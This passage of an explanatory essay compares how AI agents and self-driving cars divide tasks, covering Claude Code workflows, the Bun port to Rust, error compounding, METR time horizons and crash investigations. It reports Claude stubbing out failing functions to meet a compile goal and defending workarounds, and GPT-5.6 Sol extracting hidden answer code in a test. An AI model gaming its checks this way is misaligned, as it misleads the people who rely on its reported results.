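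Some researchers want requests divided in a form that software can check. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) model a "host agent" that turns a request into a graph of sub-tasks, with arrows from each sub-task to those that depend on it. In their example, "create a budget and invest $1,000", one agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk, and a third makes the investment. A safety rule can then forbid the third agent from investing until the second has finished, and software can check the graph against that rule. But a lead model that writes its instructions in ordinary prose, and adds helpers as results come in, may never produce the graph that this check requires.

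### Working within limited memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The loop steadily fills this window because it adds every tool call and result to the history. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, the software cut off text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the lead model saved its plan to a separate memory before doing anything else.

Anthropic's engineers also had agents summarise each completed phase of work and store the important points outside the context window. An agent running out of room could hand over to a new one with an empty window. Helpers could save long results as files and give the lead model only a reference to them, which avoided losing details as one model restated another's findings. Codex has its own strategies for managing context, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

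Summaries can also omit information that matters for safety. Suppose the user had told the assistant an hour earlier never to move calls with Ana. If the summary kept "move the dentist appointment" but dropped that instruction, the assistant would still have its goal but not the limit on how to reach it. The action log would contain the original instruction, but the input to the model choosing step 9 would not.

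### Plans written as program code

Claude Code can now keep the plan outside the model's context window. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives the example of checking a web application for pages missing a login check. The program has one helper list the relevant files, starts another helper for each file, and collects what they find. It stores the order of the steps and the intermediate results, so the original model receives only the final answer. A single session can run tens to hundreds of helpers in parallel, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*.

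Anthropic's older distinction between workflows, where code sets the path, and agents, where the model does, no longer separates these cases cleanly, because here the model writes the code that sets the path. The model chooses the sub-goals, but they stay fixed during the run, and a person can read them beforehand.

Whether anyone reads the program before it runs depends on the settings. In the more cautious modes, Claude Code shows the planned phases before each run and offers the full program for inspection. In automatic mode it asks for approval only before the first workflow, and in the mode that bypasses permissions it doesn't ask at all. The program sets only the top-level sub-goals, so a helper told to "audit this file" chooses its own steps.

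Claude Code's research mode is now a workflow of this kind. It searches from several angles, compares the sources, and has helpers vote on each claim. The report omits claims that fail and marks those the helpers couldn't check as unverified. The program contains the checking step, so the lead model can't skip it by stopping early. A companion example from Anthropic uses a workflow to check the claims in a draft investor letter, partly to ensure that the verification happens.

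### Porting Bun

Developers have given models much larger jobs as the models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, have grown. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such job. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software, and Jarred Sumner wrote it in the programming language Zig. Zig leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and Bun had many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many memory-management mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. The work took 11 days and about 50 dynamic workflows, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising it. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model were working at once.

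Sumner set the main stages himself. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A separate workflow determined how long the program needed to keep each piece of data and recorded the results for other copies of Claude to use. Sumner tried the translation on 3 files before running it on all 1,448. After that, separate workflows repaired about 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's individual commands to run, and dealt with the tests that still failed.

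Within a workflow, one copy of Claude typically wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the compiler had accepted new code, but a reviewer noticed that it released a piece of memory while another component still needed it.

Two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude were disrupting one another's work because they shared a folder and some ran commands that affected all of it. Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This met the sub-goal as he had worded it, but the replacement functions did nothing. Claude also wrote long comments to defend its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject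 any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks, eventually passed on all six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. He merged the new code on 14 May. At Anthropic's prices for outside customers, the model's work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner has since counted 19 faults that the translation introduced, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Bun added a file to a list inside a debugging check. Zig always runs that check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so that version never added the file.

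Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released. The estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is his own. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including some from Bun. This is outside evidence that the new version is in use, but it doesn't confirm how Sumner produced it.

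The translation was also unusually easy to divide. The old program defined what the new one had to do, each of its files could serve as a sub-task, and the tests worked for either language. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks had fewer independent parts than research did, and a translation like this one doesn't contradict that. Someone who asks an assistant to arrange a parent's move to a care home doesn't have a million checks to run on the result.

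The change added more than a million lines, so Sumner could not have read every one carefully. He read a good deal of the code and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching real differences between the old and new versions. When he found a fault, he tried to correct the workflow that had produced it rather than repair the code by hand. His confidence in the result rested partly on the tests and partly on how he had organised the work.

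### The car and the assistant compared

The table compares a typical self-driving car with a typical tool-using assistant.

| | Self-driving car | Chat assistant with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Driving, on the roads and in the conditions that its maker allows | Anything that its tools permit, from searching to paying |
| Who defines the sub-goals | Engineers in a classical design; in an end-to-end model, training replaces many explicit sub-goals | The model, unless a person or a program fixes them first |
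| Speed of decisions | About ten new trajectories a second | Often seconds or more per step; whole tasks can take minutes or days |
| Reversibility | It can correct its course but can't undo a collision | It can often restore a file, but may be unable to recall a message or payment |
| Safe stopping state | A minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop | None that suits every task |
| Who can inspect the steps | Mainly the maker, unless it shares its logs | The user or developer can usually see tool calls, but not always the reasoning |

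A minimal risk condition is the stable state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue, such as standing at the side of the road. An assistant can stop between any two tool calls, but stopping may leave things in a bad state. If the assistant in the dentist example had stopped after step 6, the user would have had no appointment. Restarting can make matters worse. When a helper in a Claude Code workflow stalls, the software restarts it with the same instructions but no record of its first attempt. Any files it had already changed stay changed, according to Anthropic. A dentist-booking helper restarted this way would look for an appointment it had already cancelled.

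The comparison is weak where the word "assistant" covers very different products. A research mode that only reads web pages can waste the user's time or mislead them, but it can't take money from their bank account. A coding agent that works on a separate copy of a program has something like a test track, since its user can discard the copy. Dantas and colleagues warn that an agent's plan can have irreversible effects, such as unauthorised payments and wrong medical recommendations. How far this warning applies to an assistant depends on its tools.

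Cars and assistants also differ in how long they can wait before acting, which a count of decisions per second doesn't measure. Traffic keeps moving while a car's software computes, and a car that does nothing on a motorway still covers about 30 metres a second. An assistant can usually wait overnight for a person to approve a payment, though a delay can still cause problems, as the user found when another patient took the Tuesday slot.

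A lead model's helpers also have more freedom than the lower levels of a car's hierarchy, though the two systems look similar in a diagram. In a classical car, the trajectory planner receives "turn left" and can return only a path with speeds. It can't choose a different destination. A helper given "find a free slot" is a general language model with tools, and it can form its own sub-goals, including some the lead model would never have written.

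## How fast do errors build up over many steps?

Moving the dentist appointment took nine tool calls, and a large programming job can take many thousands. Every step is another chance for a mistake, so an agent that rarely gets a step wrong may still fail at most long tasks. How quickly the risk of failure grows depends on whether the agent catches its mistakes and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

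### The simplest model

If an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *s*ⁿ. With *s* = 0.99, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With *s* = 0.999, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task the agent can complete with a required success rate *q*:

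*n* = ln(*q*) / ln(*s*)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at *s* = 0.99 and 693 steps at *s* = 0.999. Raising the success rate of each step by 0.9 percentage points therefore allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

By the same arithmetic, an agent with *s* = 0.99 has a 13% chance of passing 200 single-step tests without an error. A safety assessor therefore cannot conclude from a perfect score on those tests that the agent can be trusted with 100 steps in a row.

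The formula also depends on what counts as a step. A self-driving car that plans ten trajectories a second plans 36,000 in an hour. If one in a thousand were bad, and each bad one made the drive fail, the car would almost never complete an hour of driving. In practice, a slightly bad trajectory seldom matters, because the car replaces it a tenth of a second later.

### Repair and voting

The model can also include error correction. If errors occur at rate *e* per step and the system corrects a share *r* of them in time, each step succeeds with probability 1 − *e*(1 − *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.9, this probability is 0.999, and all 100 steps of a task succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without correction. Correcting 90% of errors therefore raises the success rate as much as reducing the error rate by 90%.

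The correction has to come before the error takes effect. A booking assistant can fix a wrong date on a form, but not after it has bought a non-refundable ticket. The check must also leave correct steps alone. If it caught nine errors in ten but spoiled 1% of the correct steps, a 100-step task would succeed only 33% of the time, less often than with no check.

Another method is to have three copies of a model answer and follow the majority. The vote can go wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has probability

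3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

For *e* = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, and 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. But the calculation assumes that the copies err independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 1% of the time and 100 steps succeed only 37% of the time, the same as with a single copy but with three times the computation. If they share half of their mistakes, the success rate is about 60%. Copies of one model have the same training and get the same instructions, so if "next Friday" is ambiguous, all three may well pick the same wrong day.

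### Small errors in learned driving

Some driving software learns to steer by imitating recordings of human drivers. Suppose a car running this software drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb. People seldom drive there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The software is now more likely to err again, and the next error may take the car further from the situations in its training data. The *s*ⁿ model assumes a constant success rate, so it leaves out this effect.

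In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the total error of an imitating model can grow with the square of the duration. A simple version of the argument starts with *ε*, the probability that the model departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would reach, and *T*, the number of steps. In the worst case, the first departure takes the car into unfamiliar situations and every later step goes wrong too. A first departure at step *t* has a probability of at most *ε* and spoils *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding these up for every *t* gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most

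*ε* (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *ε* *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

With *ε* = 0.001 and 100 steps, this limit is about 5 wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if the error rate had stayed constant. For 200 steps it is about 20, compared with 0.2, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the limit.

Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes the method, the model and the expert share control while software records the situations they reach, and the expert supplies the right action for each. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat. The data then includes examples of cars drifting towards the kerb and the steering that brings them back. If the expert can recover from the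 model's mistakes with little further error, the error grows only in proportion to *T*. The researchers tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game and on playing *Super Mario Bros.* Using it on public roads would be more dangerous, because a half-trained model would make its mistakes around other people.

The quadratic figure is an upper bound, and many learned drivers stay well below it because they steer back after an error. But an open-loop test on recorded drives estimates only *ε*. Two models with the same *ε* could perform very differently on the road if only one can recover from its own errors.

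### Language models on long, simple tasks

Language models can also get worse after a mistake. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the researchers supplied the plan and the facts, the model only had to carry out the plan.

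All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

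Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result rather than to continue the text. Another is that their earlier reasoning no longer appeared in the history. Removing earlier turns also helped the models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem. Starting a fresh context window can therefore keep an agent's old mistakes from causing new ones, although it may also remove instructions the agent still needs.

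The researchers also measured how many additions a model could perform in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the *s*ⁿ model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. Newer models have since replaced all four. The test is also much more clearly defined than an agent's usual work, since it has one correct path and gives no credit for repairing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

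*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle whose shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A system can make only about one error per 1.5 million steps if it is to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. MAKER handled each move separately and collected answers from a language model until one answer was three votes ahead. It completed the puzzle without an error. Most of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting, after which the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. A few moves needed far more votes, which suggested that the model's errors on them were correlated. To limit the effect of such errors, MAKER discarded suspicious answers before counting.

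In Sinha and colleagues' test, by contrast, majority voting only marginally increased the length of the tasks a model could complete. Voting works when the right answer is also the most common one. A puzzle with a known position and one correct next move suits voting well, and more votes can be sampled without moving a disk. A booking assistant can vote on which hotel to choose, but there may be no single right answer, and once it has paid for a room, it can't repeat the vote under the same conditions.

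### METR's time horizons

Real tasks rarely have a known number of steps, so METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. The researchers timed people on tasks in software engineering and related fields, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve to the results to predict an agent's success rate at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

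METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts new measurements, warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also does not cover all two-hour work, since most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically.

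Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow the *s*ⁿ model, with *n* counting minutes of human work instead of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task, giving its success rate a half-life of one hour. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many sub-tasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

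Under this model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which anyone can check against METR's figures. Ord calculated the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for two OpenAI models. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its figures in December 2025.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
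| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. The last result is much harder to reconcile with a constant failure rate, which would have given Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate would imply.

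One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that survives the early steps has understood the problem. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopted this view. (Statisticians call the failure rate a hazard rate, which has nothing to do with hazards in safety engineering.) A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

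*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, *λ* sets the time scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes. A value of 1 gives a constant rate, and a lower value gives a falling one. Most models came out near 0.6, and humans at about 0.37. But Opus 4.5 had much the same *k* as other models, although its ratio of 0.09 would require a value of about 0.48. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected noise.

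A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose that, at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. The hard tasks pull its success rate below 80% early on, and the easy ones keep it near 50% for hours.

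METR's data for GPT-5 shows such differences between tasks. On tasks near its 50% horizon, the agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs of a task would rarely have had the same result.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that when the ratio is 0.25 or lower and the success curve has the shape METR uses, a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can always produce exactly the same curve. So the fall in *k* that persuaded Ord may reflect differences between tasks rather than changes in the failure rate during a task.

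Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the agent fails at a constant rate *c* per hour, its chance of succeeding in two separate one-hour runs is e⁻ᶜ × e⁻ᶜ = e⁻²ᶜ, the same as its chance of completing one two-hour run. The two chances are equal for easy and hard tasks alike, so their averages across tasks are equal too. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, and succeeding in both one-hour runs is as likely as completing a single run of more than two hours. If the rate rises, the equivalent single run is shorter than two hours.

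Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence that the failure rate falls. Across 20 models in the newer suite, two successful one-hour runs were typically about as likely as one successful run of about 1.6 hours, which suggests a rising rate. For the five leading models in the older suite, this result held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. But in the newer suite, the evidence disappeared for the leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

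The test also assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm. Two-hour tasks may be more than twice as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks. Zhao's preprint calls for experiments that vary the length of the same task. It lists Sinha and colleagues' study and a 2026 experiment by Thomas Serval among those that track errors step by step or vary length this way.

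These curves can't yet be used to estimate reliably how long a task an agent could complete 99% of the time. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would give about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 would give about 15 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data almost equally well but differ by a factor of 20 at this level. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, 3 impossible tasks out of 228 would limit even a perfect agent to a 98.7% success rate.

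### The newest measurements

The 50% horizon has also become harder to measure, because the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours, but METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

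METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder gives the model's time horizon as 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR considers neither figure reliable.

METR published its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Progress on tasks that software can check remained exponential, but models did worse where the work required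 judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

Ordinary work may resemble the second kind of task more than the first. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's tasks are too clear-cut to predict workplace performance. Naam cites internal OpenAI data showing that the 80% horizon for real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam is a critic of forecasts of fast progress, but OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite (Newsroom America).

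For safety assurance, what counts as a failure matters as much as the length of the task. An agent that stops halfway and asks for help fails a METR task, though it may have done what a careful user would want. The assistant that moved the dentist appointment took steps without asking, but it would have passed a test that checked only the new booking.

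## If every part meets its requirement, is the whole system safe?

Safety engineers often divide a system's safety argument the same way the system divides its task. They set a requirement for each part, collect evidence that the part meets it, and then argue that the parts together make a safe system. That inference has failed on public roads in cases where much of the software worked as specified.

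### Why engineers divide the argument

Testing a whole system thoroughly is often impossible. Suppose a car's software has four parts, and each can face 1,000 conditions that differ in some important way. Testing each part separately takes 4,000 tests, but testing every combination takes a trillion (1,000⁴).

Division also lets engineers check each part with a different method. They can use equations of motion to prove that a controller keeps the car close to its planned path, but they have to estimate statistically how often a neural network misses a pedestrian. If the company later changes the cameras, it can retest perception and keep the existing evidence for the controller, provided that the new cameras deliver everything the controller needed from the old ones.

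### Assume-guarantee contracts

That proviso is what an assume-guarantee contract writes down. It states that a component will deliver a certain property provided that its inputs satisfy a certain condition. A simple car might have two:

- Perception assumes that its sensors are clean and that nothing blocks their view. It guarantees to report every pedestrian within 50 metres.
- The planner assumes that it receives a report of every pedestrian within 50 metres. It guarantees to stop the car before reaching any of them.

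If perception has the contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) and the planner has (*A*₂, *G*₂), and *G*₁ implies *A*₂, then *G*₂ holds whenever *A*₁ does. The car therefore stops if its sensors are clean and its view is clear. Neither team needs to know how the other's software works.

The planner's contract is incomplete because stopping distance depends on speed and grip. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres during a one-second delay and another 19 while braking at 5 m/s², so it stops in about 33 metres. At 70 km/h it needs 57 metres. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 62 metres even from 50 km/h. The contract therefore also needs assumptions about speed and grip, which some other part of the car has to guarantee.

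In a closed loop, the assumptions can be circular. Perception may work only if the car turns gently enough to keep the images from blurring, while the planner may turn gently only if perception's reports are correct. Engineers can break the circle by arguing forward in time: correct reports up to now lead to a gentle movement next, which leads to another correct report. But neither contract covers what happens after a wrong report.

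Read strictly, a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. If the planner's guarantee assumes that perception will report a pedestrian at 50 metres and the first report comes at 48, the guarantee no longer applies, even though a car doing 50 km/h still has plenty of room to stop. Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust contracts", in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee by no more than a proportional amount. This requires a way to measure the violation. The pedestrian's distance can be measured in metres, but no comparable measure exists for how far an assistant's written plan departs from what the user meant.

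### Splitting a strict requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a rule that looks similar but rests on a different argument. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest. The grade depends on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it.

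Engineers can replace one ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B requirements on separate components, or with one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. Each component must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers must check whether a single cause could disable both components, and whether one component's failure could make the other fail. The ASIL D rules apply again when they integrate the components.

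The ISO rule applies to redundant components, where only one has to work. A camera system and a radar system that can each trigger the brakes might qualify. The perception and planning components in the earlier example do not, because both must work for the car to stop.

Whether failures are independent matters far more for redundant parts than for parts in a chain. If perception and the planner each fail in one encounter in 1,000, the chain fails in at most two in 1,000, however the failures are related. Two redundant braking systems that each fail once in 1,000 encounters will both fail only once in a million if their failures are independent. But if 5% of each system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy spray, both will fail about once in 20,000 encounters, roughly 50 times as often.

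Learned components make independence harder to show. Two neural networks may run on separate chips and still miss the same cyclist because their training data contained few cyclists at night. ISO 26262 is also mainly concerned with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and a network that misses an unusual cyclist may not be malfunctioning at all. (A companion standard deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough.)

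### What has to be true for the parts to add up

The assumptions in the contracts must hold on the road, not just in tests. If the safety argument multiplies failure rates, the failures must be independent. The engineers must also have found every way the parts affect one another.

The last of these is the hardest to check. Five components form 10 pairs, while 20 form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Components can also interact in ways that don't involve the data they send each other. Two may try to control the brakes at the same time, or one may move the car while another is still identifying what the car has hit. If nobody has thought of such an interaction, there will be no requirement written for it, and every component can pass all its tests even if the interaction is dangerous.

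### Uber, 2018: a detected pedestrian without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

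Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. Over the next few seconds the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an "other" object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software used the labels to predict where an object would go. According to the NTSB, whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept ignoring positions that together would have shown something moving steadily across the road. It also treated an "other" object with no history as standing still, and it had no way to expect a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Arizona Public Radio's *New Report Issued In Fatal Crash Involving Self-Driving Car In Tempe* (2019) summarised this last limitation as an inability to anticipate jaywalkers.

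The software recognised a bicycle directly in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, during which the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. But the car sounded its alert only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. By then even full braking could not have prevented the collision, and Uber had designed the software to slow the car only gradually in such cases. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. By simple arithmetic, braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to below 30 km/h.

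The radar did its job by detecting an object in good time, and the delay also worked as designed. But there was no requirement to keep an object's history when its label changed, which concerned both the component that assigned labels and the one that predicted paths. The delay also depended on an attentive operator, and nothing in the car ensured that the operator was paying attention. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

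Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could have served as a backup, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for deciding between commands from two systems. Each system worked alone, but the interaction between them was unsolved. Volvo, which has an interest in the result, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

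### Cruise, 2023: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the car's software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. As a result, the car pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

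Engineers include pulling over as a fixed sub-goal because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The planner carried it out competently, moving the car slowly towards the side of the road. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is underneath the car or pressed against it, and no part of the software guaranteed that. The perception software searched for people the car might hit, and the collision detection software classified the impact. Cruise needed a rule that, after any contact that might involve a person, the car must not move until that person's location is known.

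In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. Better classification of impacts would also have helped, but the sub-goal would still have depended on a single judgement that the software had already got wrong.

Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise employees who knew about the dragging did not clearly tell regulators about it. They relied on a video of the crash, but poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings. An official who learned only that the car had braked and stopped would have known about the parts that worked, but not about the dragging.

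### Waymo, 2026: avoiding one hazard by entering another

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The company explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. No collisions or injuries occurred, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

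Waymo describes the Phoenix cases as failures of recognition. The Bay Area cases are more relevant here. In its filing to NHTSA, Waymo attributes them to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the zone, or to both. Waymo doesn't say in the filing how many of the seven cars had recognised the zone or what the other hazards were.

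When the problem was priority, the part that avoided other hazards worked correctly. A car can meet the requirements "keep clear of a lorry drifting into your lane" and "stay out of the closed lane" on almost every drive. When it can't meet both, it needs a ranking, and testing each requirement alone won't show whether that ranking is right. In a classical planner, an engineer could look up how the software weighs the two. Waymo's planner generates trajectories with a learned model, so training may determine much of the ranking.

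In the first version of the filing, from 17 June, Waymo promised software to help the cars keep out of construction zones and notice when they were inside one, along with further operating procedures. The version it submitted to NHTSA on 2 July is more specific. The new software recognises these zones better, gives them higher priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made operational changes, including more remote assistance for cars that enter a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

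Changing how the software ranks hazards against each other can affect how it handles all of them. If it now gives too much weight to cones, a car might brake hard in front of the lorry. Waymo would therefore need to retest how its cars avoid the other hazards, even if that part of the software hadn't changed. The filing doesn't describe the tests behind the new ranking.

The sequence of repairs is another reason for caution. After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until its cars were better at recognising and responding to closures. The Bay Area incidents came four weeks after its safety committee first met about Phoenix. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who often criticises the company, asks why its quick fixes keep failing and whether the switch to end-to-end machine learning is a cause. The filing does not settle that,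 but he also asks how Waymo validates such fixes, which is a fair question.

### Three contracts for one agent

Contracts are harder to write for assistants, whose parts and sub-goals may change from one task to the next. Bensalem and colleagues suggest dividing the checks by when the necessary information becomes available, instead of by component. Their proposal has three layers, and each layer's guarantee is the next one's assumption.

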